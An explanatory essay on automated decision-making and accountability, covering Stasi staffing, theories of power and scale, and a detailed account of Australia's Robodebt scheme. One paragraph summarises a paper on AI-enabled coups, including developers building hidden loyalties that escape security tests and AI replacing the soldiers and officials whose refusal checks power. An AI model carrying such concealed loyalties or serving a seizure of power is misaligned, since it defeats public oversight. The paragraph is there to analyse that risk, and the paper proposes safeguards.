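# Delegating Decisions to Automated Systems: Scale, Granularity and Accountability

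## What limited human power over others, and what automation changes

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that an official, a manager or a soldier would otherwise make. Welfare agencies use it to work out who gets a benefit and who owes money back. Banks use it for loans, employers for sorting applicants, ride-hailing companies for setting pay, and armed forces for choosing targets. The software ranges from a few lines of arithmetic to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data instead of a programmer's instructions. For most questions about power, this difference matters less than one might expect. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that scholars were already describing mass "dataveillance" and diffuse accountability in computing systems between 1988 and 2008, well before current AI.

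In this section, an automated decision is an outcome for a person that software determines, whether or not a human formally signs it. Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide cases that a person or office would otherwise decide. Scale is how many people or cases one decision rule reaches, and how fast. Granularity is how finely decisions can vary between people, moments or acts. Discretion is an official's freedom to depart from a rule, or not to enforce it, in a particular case.

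Anyone who held power over many people used to need subordinates to exercise it, and those subordinates were slow, expensive, poorly informed and sometimes unwilling.

### Hours, wages and obedience

A caseworker who spends two hours on each file gets through about 1,000 files in a working year of 2,000 hours. Checking a million files a year therefore takes 1,000 caseworkers, plus supervisors, offices and training. An agency that cannot afford this checks fewer files. Much of the leeway people enjoyed probably came from these costs and had little to do with any legal right.

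The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, shows how far a state could push against the limit with human labour. It had 91,015 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, according to the historian Jens Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the official archive's handbook on the ministry. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so there was one full-time employee for every 180 people. Including unofficial informants, usually estimated at about 189,000 at the end, the ratio was roughly one for every 59.

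Much of this workforce did not watch anybody. About 51 per cent did operational work, broadly defined to include management. In the 1980s, 22 per cent of the ministry's staff were guards, and 6.7 per cent, or some 6,100 people, did typing. The table shows these shares of the 1989 total converted into hours, again assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Staff counted | Number | Inhabitants per employee | Staff hours per inhabitant per year |
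|---|---|---|---|
| All full-time staff | 91,015 | 180 | 11.1 |
| Operational work, broadly defined | about 46,400 | 353 | 5.7 |
| "Political-operative" officers, the core of the secret-police work | about 13,650 | 1,201 | 1.7 |

An hour and forty minutes a year allows little surveillance, so the ministry had to choose whom to watch. The branch that dealt with political opposition had almost 1,500 full-time staff nationwide in autumn 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. The ministry watched the armed forces more closely. Its military branch was responsible for just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees in 1986. The branch had 2,223 posts in 1989 and ran 22,585 informants in 1987, the Stasi-Mediathek also reports. That is about one post for every 135 people watched and one informant for every 13. Half the posts went to officers who ran informants,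 so each handled about 20.

Watching one soldier thus took nearly 15 staff hours a year. If each post cost an assumed round figure of 60,000 euros a year in today's money, this surveillance cost about 440 euros a year per soldier, and the ministry as a whole cost about 330 euros a year per inhabitant. Both figures exclude buildings, equipment and the informants' own time.

Costs of this kind grow with the number of people watched. The ministry's staff rose by 122.9 per cent between 1968 and 1982, and Gieseke concludes that only the supply of personnel and materials seems to have held this growth back, and only to a limited degree. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze, citing the demands on the economy, smaller birth cohorts, and cuts in money and materials that would affect pay, offices and housing. Annual growth fell from about 4 per cent to under 2 per cent, but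 did not stop until 1987.

Manual surveillance is labour-intensive and expensive, Lazar notes, and automated surveillance is neither. A firm that uses a language-processing program to monitor its employees' messages pays little extra for each additional employee. But someone still has to question, arrest or dismiss the people a program picks out, unless the consequence is automatic too, as with a debt notice or a locked account.

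The need for obedience also limited the ministry's power. Another reason Mielke gave for the 1983 freeze was that a large workforce was itself a security risk. To secure loyalty, the ministry applied its political requirements to everyone from the kitchen helpers to the minister, and by 1987 some 81 per cent of the staff were members of the ruling party or candidates for membership. Even so, every order passed through people who could leak, soften or ignore it.

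This dependence can decide the outcome of a crisis. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and troops assembled there did not attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, when the Stasi still had some 91,000 employees. It is debatable how much of the restraint came from unwillingness and how much from the lack of a clear order, but a crackdown needed thousands of people prepared to carry it out.

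*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and officials. The chance that they will refuse protects a country even from leaders who hold formal command. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A head of state could replace military and government staff with systems loyal to one person. Developers could build in hidden loyalties that escape security tests and emerge only after deployment. A small group could also keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking for itself. The paper's proposed remedies include rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

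How worrying this is depends on how much of the work of coercion machines can take over and how they respond to unlawful orders. A regime that automates its offices but needs drivers, mechanics and infantry still depends on subordinates. A system that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a new kind of check. Human refusal has a poor record as an everyday safeguard. The Stasi's staff, for example, carried out their orders for almost forty years. In ordinary administration, there is a smaller check, because a clerk who thinks a demand looks wrong can put the file aside. Software that issues the demand removes this check, since no clerk has to agree first.

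### Degree, scope and concentration

Lazar defines the kind of power that grows when these limits fall. A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, and B cannot do the same to A. Withholding a benefit affects B's interests. Software that blocks the copying of a film affects B's options, and it needs no penalty because it makes copying impossible. A search engine's ranking affects B's beliefs.

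The power of one person, A, over another, B, varies in degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much A can do to B and how reliably. Deciding whether B lives is a much greater power than deciding which advertisements B sees. Scope is the share of B's life and choices that A can affect. Concentration depends on how many people A has such power over. Lazar argues that automated systems raise all three because they let fewer people affect more choices in more lives. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. If the chief executive of its maker, Northpointe, prefers one understanding of fairness to another, that choice affects thousands of cases in different US jurisdictions. Previously, no individual could have influenced bail decisions so widely except through legislation or the courts.

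A tiny effect on each person can also add up to a lot of power over a group. Someone who can shift each voter's behaviour by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one of them, but may still decide the election if the electorate is evenly divided.

Automation can raise the degree of power even when the legal penalty stays the same. Lazar claims that making a penalty more certain adds to its weight in a person's deliberation, just as making it more severe does. The expected cost of a breach is the fine multiplied by the probability of enforcement. With a fine of 200 euros and a one-in-twenty chance of enforcement, that is 10 euros. Automatic enforcement makes the fine certain, which raises the expected cost to 200 euros. At the old level of enforcement, a legislature would have had to raise the fine to 4,000 euros to get the same result.

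Lazar's example is a car lease under a "smart contract", an agreement that software executes by itself. If the customer misses a payment, the software disables the car until payments resume. Previously, the lender had to rely on debt collection, which often failed. The debt is no larger, but the lender has more power over the customer. The equivalence is only a rough guide, because people do not weigh risks strictly by the formula. Still, if a legislature set a penalty high because officials would catch few offenders, the law becomes much harsher once software catches all of them.

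Lazar argues that this sort of power needs justifying even when its holder uses it well, because it threatens individual freedom, places some people above others who should be their equals, and takes decisions about shared life away from those who live it. Good results may outweigh these objections but do not answer them. So there are three tests, the first of which, the "what" test, is whether the power serves justified ends. The "how" test is whether it follows proper procedure, which includes treating like cases consistently, giving reasons that the affected person can understand, providing a way to contest the result, and being able to dismiss decision-makers who persistently misbehave. The "who" test is whether the decision-makers had the authority to decide such a matter.

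A system can be well designed even if the wrong people made the design decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple to work properly on most phones. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. This objection rests on the value of self-government, so readers who care only about outcomes will find it fussy. The argument includes no evidence that public authorities would have chosen better.

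### When more becomes different

Counting how many people a decision reaches can hide a change in what the decision does. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) separate two ideas that people confuse when they use the word "scale".

"Scale is more" describes cases in which the same kind of effect grows with the amount of an activity. In the simplest version, each act does harm x and n acts do harm n × x, though the growth need not be linear. "Scale is different" describes cases in which new kinds of effect appear beyond some amount. The example given is vaccination. Herd immunity, the condition in which a disease no longer spreads easily, appears only once vaccination reaches a threshold, so a country at 80 per cent of that threshold has no herd immunity.

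McKenna and Hartzog describe four changes that can come with scale:

- The affected population can change. With enough data about some people, a company learns patterns that it can use on others who never supplied any.
- New problems can emerge. If every employer's system contains the same bias, the same applicants may find a whole career closed to them (systemic exclusion).
- Old assumptions about costs and benefits can fail. Anyone may read a public web page and take notes, but time and expense kept people from doing so for millions of pages. Scraping programs removed the expense, and with it the obscurity that had protected the people on those pages.
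- Remedies can stop working. A right to delete one's own data may help in a single case and do very little about a system built on patterns in a whole population.

The boundary is blurry in places, and McKenna and Hartzog do not claim that the four changes are entirely distinct. Privacy notices are a hard case because each one takes a little attention, and one could say that these small demands add up. They say instead that an environment full of notices makes meaningful choice impossible even for a single notice. That seems right as a description of what happens to people, though one could still insist on counting it as "more".

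The distinction between harms that grow in proportion to the number of victims and harms that exist only in the aggregate matters for remedies. US law often multiplies a fixed sum by the number of victims, for instance $10,000 for each person wiretapped. This fits the first kind of harm but misses the second. Greater scale does not always favour more regulation. Lawmakers required artificial engine noise for electric cars because pedestrians listened for engines. If nearly all cars are quiet, pedestrians are likely to stop listening, and the reason for the rule weakens.

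Surveillance involves both kinds of change. Facial recognition that misidentifies people does more harm the more widely police forces and businesses use it. Once cameras everywhere use it, everyone loses their anonymity in public, even the people it identifies correctly. The Stasi had less than two hours of a core officer's time per inhabitant per year, far too little to end public anonymity.

### One rule for everyone, or one decision each

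Law has always been able to reach millions of people at once, as a speed limit does with a single sentence. Such a rule has great scale and very little granularity, which has advantages for the people under it. They can all read the same words, and a driver who thinks the limit is absurd can find plenty of others who agree and petition the same legislature with them.

A doctor's assessment or a judge's sentence fits the individual but takes up a trained person's time, so institutions reserved this treatment for a limited number of cases and put everyone else under general categories. Software weakens this trade-off because it can apply one procedure to millions of people, return a different result for each, and change the results the next day.

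In online advertising, as Lazar describes it, a system profiles people, sends each the message most likely to work on them, then learns from the response and adjusts. Any one person's behaviour may change only slightly, but the effect on the population is real. Each person sees one message and has nothing to compare it with. The same difficulty arises with individually set prices, wages and benefits. Someone who gets a bad result cannot easily tell whether it was an error, a policy or a judgment about them personally, and a grievance that would have been a political matter under a general rule stays private.

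An automated system can make fine-grained distinctions between people without judging each one individually. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a car insurer that quotes a high price to a very skilled driver because the driver owns a bright red sports car, and owners of such cars have had many accidents. The driver objects to paying for other people's crashes. More data would let the insurer compare the driver with a smaller and more similar group, but a prediction learned from past cases always treats a person as one of a group, so it can miss the circumstance that makes that person an exception.

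### Who has to answer

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Examples include a minister before parliament and a company before a court. Publishing a report on its own software does not make an agency accountable in this sense unless someone can question the agency about the report and act on the answers.

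Automation makes it harder to identify who made a decision. The official at the counter did not write the rule, the programmer followed a specification, the supplier has no dealings with the public, and the minister has never seen the code. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that software disperses accountability because the decision seems to come from no one. Having a person sign off on the decision does not necessarily solve the problem, since that person may lack the time, information or authority to change anything.

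A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person had both enough control and enough knowledge to be fairly blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what the machines will do. Lazar goes further, arguing that a system very likely has power over people itself if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control.

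The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* that "the computer decided" is a fallacy, because humans determine what automation decides and somebody approved the system for its purpose. Kroll observes that social networks cite the complexity of their ranking systems to avoid explaining to users why a post appeared. Yet when asked whether the next version will reduce revenue, their executives explain knowledgeably how the company predicts, monitors and tunes the system.

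Both positions can be true of the same case. Often one person, such as a manager, could have switched a system off but did not know what it was doing, while another, such as an engineer, knew but had no power to switch it off. Neither deserves the whole blame, but a forum can call to account the organisation that divided the work this way. A responsibility gap would then remain only if the system behaved in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and nobody could reasonably have tested it further, limited it or held it back. Far fewer harms meet these conditions than officials and companies say no one was responsible for.

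### Bureaucracies worked at scale too

A sceptic might say that little of this is new. Armies, tax offices and welfare departments processed people by category long before computers, and they were not known for openness or warmth. The Stasi hid even its size. Western publications of the 1980s put its staff at around 25,000, less than a third of the real number. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, later claimed that Mielke had told him 35,000, a claim Gieseke finds hard to believe.

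Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that individual human minds are black boxes, as defenders of machine learning like to say, but argue that automated systems should be compared with bureaucracies. Banks, employers and governments rarely let one person decide such matters alone. They use bureaucracies, with formal rules and many people in defined roles. Bureaucracies often have procedural protections, such as a duty to give reasons and an opportunity to challenge errors, precisely because individual officials are inscrutable and make mistakes. An automated system that takes over a bureaucracy's work should therefore meet the same demands, even if humans cannot explain themselves either.

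Kroll also treats bureaucracy and software as similar, since both turn facts into outcomes by rule. They differ in how they handle mistakes. An official can realise that a rule makes no sense in a particular case and fix the problem or pass it to someone who can, whereas a program simply applies the rule. Its errors also spread quickly, because organisations automate to make decisions faster and for more people.

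Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment of how much care sick people needed, which included a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone who had met the person would have seen that this was absurd, but the software used only what was entered in the field. In their second case, humans were present throughout but believed flawed software, and British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years.

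Kroll's own main example gives the sceptic unexpected support. The Stanford hospital system used a points formula to allocate its scarce COVID-19 vaccine. The formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection, so it ranked senior staff above the younger doctors and nurses who treated patients. Only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents, its doctors in training, were in the first group. When this came to light, the team in charge reviewed the list and added two, while hundreds of senior staff who worked from home kept their places. A committee working by hand could have produced the same list. The failure came from the choice of weights and from the people who had the authority to correct the result but hardly used it.

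Bureaucracies applied rules to large numbers of people long before automation, and some disasters blamed on algorithms are ordinary bad administration. But a bureaucracy could reach millions of people only by employing thousands, each of whom saw some of the cases and could slow the work down, notice a pattern, make an exception or talk to a journalist. An automated system can reach as many people with far fewer employees.

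Those same employees were also a source of injustice, which is the best argument for automating some of their work. Kroll notes that a banker who is free to make exceptions will often make them for existing customers and the well-connected. Two identical applicants can get different answers because different employees handled their files. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan agree that automation helps with this kind of arbitrariness, because someone has to fix the rule in advance and the software then applies it the same way every time. Automation doesn't help when the rule itself has no good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

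Using software can also force an institution to state its goals. In research that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss, Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that US housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, and rarely made their reasons explicit. To use a system that predicts need, the authorities would have had to define need first. But the discussion also becomes narrower, because aims that are hard to measure tend to be left out, and an institution may settle for whatever target it already has data on.

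Record-keeping is probably the strongest part of the case for automation. An automated system can store the facts it received, the rule in force and the result for every case, whereas nobody can replay an official's thoughts. Kroll argues that such records make a complete form of oversight possible. An investigator could rerun a million decisions under a corrected rule and find each person who lost out, which would have been too expensive for any paper office. This requires the operator to keep the records with the version of the rule that applied on the day, and a court, an auditor or the affected person must be able to demand them.

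## Robodebt: welfare debts raised by calculation

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, began it as a pilot in early 2015 and moved it online in 2016. Services Australia lists four official names for its successive versions, including Online Compliance Intervention and Check and Update Past Income. In every version, the department calculated some debts by income averaging, which treats a person's annual income as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts.

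The scheme removed the limit that staff time had placed on how many suspected overpayments the department could pursue. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 a year. By the end of 2016, the department was sending out about that many notices a week.

### From a yearly total to a debt

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Employers, however, reported pay to the tax office as a total for the year. The scheme turned the yearly total into a debt in five steps:

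1. The department's computers compared the income in the tax records with the income the person had declared to Centrelink, the government's welfare service, and picked out the mismatches.
2. The department wrote to the person, who had to go online and confirm or correct the tax figure.
3. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the total without entering fortnightly amounts, the software spread the total evenly over the period it covered. A full year has 26 fortnights.
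4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from this assumed income. The department claimed the difference as a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty on top.
5. The department then collected the money. It could deduct it from current benefits, demand repayments from people who had left the system, hire debt collectors and seize tax refunds.

In this example, a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The table uses a benefit of A$530 a fortnight. The first A$104 of fortnightly income does not reduce it, each dollar from A$104 to A$254 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduces it by 60 cents. These figures are close to the 2016 rules for a single adult.

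| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | A$530.00 |
| Correct benefit | none claimed | A$530.00 |
| Benefit according to the averaged figure | none claimed | A$7.40 |
| Invented overpayment | A$0 | A$522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, the invented overpayment comes to A$6,793.80, or A$7,473.18 with the penalty. The tax record and everything the person declared to Centrelink are accurate. The debt results entirely from moving half of the wages into months when the person had no job.

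Averaging gives the correct benefit reduction for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. For others, the result can be too high or too low. Someone who spends ten fortnights on benefit, and earns A$1,000 in one of them and nothing in the others, has average earnings of A$100 a fortnight. That is below the A$104 threshold, so the calculation shows no reduction, although the correct reduction for the fortnight with earnings is A$522.60. A program that searches for overpayments sends no notice in such a case, so the mistakes in people's favour did not offset the mistakes against them.

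Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits people with stable earnings all year, but many benefit recipients have irregular earnings. Students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, so a year of tax records can combine months of full-time work with months of study. The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

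### Who did the checking

Before Robodebt, the department had already been comparing tax and welfare records nationwide since 2004, and it found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Officers investigated roughly one in fifteen, choosing those with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), a mismatch only triggered a manual review, in which a compliance officer searched the file for relevant information. If needed, the officer could also ask the employer when the person had worked.

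Robodebt dropped this review. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers, the department went from a limited release of notices to sending more than 20,000 a week in the run-up to Christmas 2016. The old rate was 20,000 a year, so this was roughly a 52-fold increase. At the new rate the department could process a year's discrepancies in 15 weeks, and it also went back through earlier years to 2010–11. By early January 2017 it had sent about 169,000 notices.

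The department left recipients to find out what they had earned in each fortnight. Social security law required the department to have evidence of a debt before claiming it, but under Robodebt a mismatch was enough, and a person who disagreed had to disprove the debt. If we assume each recipient spent four hours looking for payslips, calling former employers and using the website, 20,000 notices a week would take 80,000 hours of unpaid work, equal to the weekly hours of 2,000 full-time employees.

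Many recipients could not do this work. Some of the debts were older than the period for which the tax office asks people to keep records, and an employer from 2010 might no longer exist. In 2016 parliament also abolished the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends restoring the limit, on the ground that welfare recipients should be treated like other debtors.

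The department marked the files of people in difficult circumstances, which should have kept some of them out of the scheme or got them more help. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how staff applied the markers inconsistently and the markers often lapsed. A person with a severe mental illness could lose the protection because a date had passed. The Royal Commission recommended that the department end automatic expiry and contact the recipient before removing a marker.

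The burden of proof also gave the department a financial interest in a confusing process. A Senate inquiry that began in 2017 called this a fundamental conflict of interest, because the department collected more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

### Why division was enough

Robodebt's central operation was dividing a yearly total by a number of fortnights, which anyone can do on a pocket calculator. It used no machine learning. The result was dangerous because the department already had access to tax records on millions of people, authority to demand repayment, and the power to take money from benefits and tax refunds. Software let the department use all three at once at low cost.

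More sophisticated software would not have solved the problem, because many different patterns of work add up to A$26,000 a year and the correct one cannot be worked out from the total. A machine-learning model could have identified recipients who probably worked irregularly, and the department could have sent their files to an officer, but the model could not have established what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight. The department needed payslips, bank records or an employer's report of each payment to establish that. Australian employers have since begun to report every pay run to the tax office, so there is now much less excuse for averaging.

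A human officer told to average income would have produced the same false debts. The official name of the 2015 version, PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention, shows that the method did not start with full automation. (PAYG, or "pay as you go", is Australia's system for deducting tax from wages.) But at 20,000 files a year, the damage would have been far smaller, and officers looking at each file would have had many chances to notice that someone had plainly been out of work during the months in question.

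### What it cost

The 2022 Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the government elected in 2022, gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not establish who, or by how much.

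In its 2015 budget, the government forecast savings of A$1.5 billion. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recouped A$785 million. It later refunded about A$751 million, which left it more than half a billion dollars worse off before it paid any compensation.

According to LSJ's report on the Royal Commission's findings, people received debt notices at Christmas that they could not pay, and young people fell into despair. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* links the scheme to a number of suicides. At a hearing in July 2020, Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department when the scheme began, denied such a connection. The next month, a senator read out letters from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving notices. A widely quoted figure is that 663 people whom the department had marked as vulnerable died soon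 after receiving a notice, but this is weaker evidence because it does not separate suicides from other deaths.

### Warnings and draft advice

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal nevertheless went to Cabinet the following year with a statement that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in a draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. At the Royal Commission, Commissioner Catherine Holmes asked a departmental lawyer whether officials simply left unfavourable advice in draft, and the lawyer said yes.

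Staff and outsiders also objected. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* collects several of their warnings from 2017. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, feared that her superiors were misleading Campbell about the scheme and emailed Campbell directly to describe how drastically the assessment of income had changed. In July a senior tax official demanded that the welfare department give an assurance about its use of tax data, and asked it to stop using the data until it did. That month the barrister Peter Hanks argued at a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful.

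These warnings complicate the idea that keeping humans in an organisation makes automation safe. Taylor acted as one would hope an official would, but the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards. The software raised debts without any officer's agreement, so Taylor could only write to people who had the power to stop the scheme.

### Winning one case at a time

Anyone with a Robodebt notice could ask the department to review it and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions. Appeals often succeeded, and Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many of the tribunal's first-level decisions rejected income averaging. The scheme still continued until 2019.

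A first-level decision settled one person's debt and did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so later recipients, and any lawyers they had, usually could not know that someone had already won the same argument. The department could have appealed to the second level, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore, but it accepted its defeats and kept averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, explained in detail in several 2017 decisions why the method was unlawful. The government did not renew Carney's appointment later that year.

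Losing appeals also cost the department little. If 500 people with average debts had won, it would have given up about A$2 million out of A$1.73 billion in debts. Most people never appealed. They assumed the department had calculated the debt correctly, could not find the documents, or paid because they were afraid of the debt collectors.

Going to court did not guarantee a ruling either. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, with help from the public legal service Victoria Legal Aid, the department recalculated the debt and reduced it to zero. This left the court with little to decide. A department can avoid a ruling on a practice for years by dropping each case it is about to lose, if it is willing to give up those debts.

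To address this, the Royal Commission recommended that the department have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that the body that replaced the tribunal publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. These routine administrative measures would probably have done more against Robodebt than a better website for appeals.

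### From the court to the Royal Commission

Deanna Amato's case ended income averaging. The government had taken her tax refund to pay an alleged debt. In November 2019 it agreed, without a trial, to court orders declaring the debt invalid, because the department had no evidence that could show she owed the money. The same month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The government did not promise refunds, which covered 470,000 debts, until May 2020.

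The Amato case settled whether the method was lawful but did not explain why the government had used it for over four years. In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, which can compel witnesses to testify and demand documents. The Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes writes in the preface to the Commission's report, which the Tasmanian Times reprints, that the inquiry expected to find out how a "patently unreliable methodology" had become government policy. Holmes was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

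The Commission was effective at the explanatory part of accountability, making officials and former ministers answer questions in public, on video. It could not punish anyone or award compensation, so other bodies had to do that.

### Compensation and named officials

A class action began in 2019. The government settled it in November 2020, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter". Reports put the settlement at about A$1.8 billion, but most of that was refunds and the cancellation of debts that had no legal basis. The compensation was A$112 million, about A$280 each if 400,000 people shared it equally.

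The Royal Commission could not award compensation, but its evidence about what officials had known gave the claimants grounds to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. Split among the same number of people as the original compensation, this would average almost A$1,200 each.

Consequences for individuals have been slower and milder. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. They included Campbell and her successor as head of the department, Renée Leon. Some serving officials were fined or demoted, but none lost their jobs. Former employees, including Campbell, who had resigned from the public service in July 2023, faced no penalty beyond the published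 findings.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had a perceived conflict of interest and should have stayed out of that decision, and the agency reconsidered. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, finds serious corrupt conduct by two of the six:

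- Mark Withnell, whom Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* identifies as the Department of Human Services' general manager of business integrity, intentionally misled officials of the other department in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, during an investigation of the scheme in 2017.

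The agency cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence against Withnell or Wilson to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Important admissions they had made during the investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

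These findings differ from the Royal Commission's, especially on Morrison. The Royal Commission criticised Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled, whereas the anti-corruption investigators accepted that Morrison had relied on departmental advice. The findings differ partly because the two bodies asked different questions. A minister can fail to make obvious inquiries without being dishonest, and only dishonesty or bad faith would have counted as corruption here. Still, if a minister need not check the advice and the department misstates the law, an unlawful policy can get through Cabinet with little personal risk.

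Officials understood Robodebt's calculation, lawyers had warned them about it, and several people could have switched it off, so there was no responsibility gap. Australia has established much about who knew what, but almost ten years after the first mass mailings, the heaviest penalties for serving officials were demotions.

### Two other benefit systems

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software mainly selected people for investigation, and officials made the ruinous decisions. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model that treated lacking Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials then stopped benefits and demanded full repayment, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The debts came from a harsh reading of the law rather than from wrong calculations. Individual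 appeals also failed for a different reason than in Australia. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Political accountability was quicker, with the Dutch government resigning over the affair in January 2021, but compensation for tens of thousands of parents has taken years.

Automated checks for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant kept people out of a benefit instead of claiming money back. Applicants had to apply online. Software compared their details with government databases and checked their bank accounts, and a deposit of more than 624 rand in a month could disqualify them even if it was a loan or a gift from a relative. People who appealed could not submit new evidence, so reviewers relied on the same kind of data that had produced the rejection. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only application,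 the bank checks, the broad definition of income and the restrictions on appeals were unlawful or unconstitutional. The government's appeal is pending. The case challenged the rules for all applicants at once, which Australian recipients did not manage until 2019. However, a wrongly rejected applicant misses a small payment, 370 rand a month at the time of the case, and gets no notice of a large debt to take to a lawyer.

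### Proposals for regulating automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, agencies should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also said that a new or existing body should monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted these recommendations. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

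In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). The government has not introduced a bill since. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the government is recommitting to something the Royal Commission recommended three years earlier.

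Two narrower rules are further along. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who commission new laws that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes administrative decisions under legislation. This is sensible but would not have prevented Robodebt, because social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions. The department lacked a lawful basis for the calculation. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that having a human review the result does not exempt them. The wording "computer program" matters because a rule that covered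 only artificial intelligence would probably miss a scheme like Robodebt, which relied on division.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more ambitious private member's bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation, lists it as before parliament, with no recorded votes. The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgments. Agencies would have to assess the risks beforehand, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and let staff override high-risk systems. A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman would audit them. The Labor government has a majority in the lower house, so the bill cannot pass there without its support.

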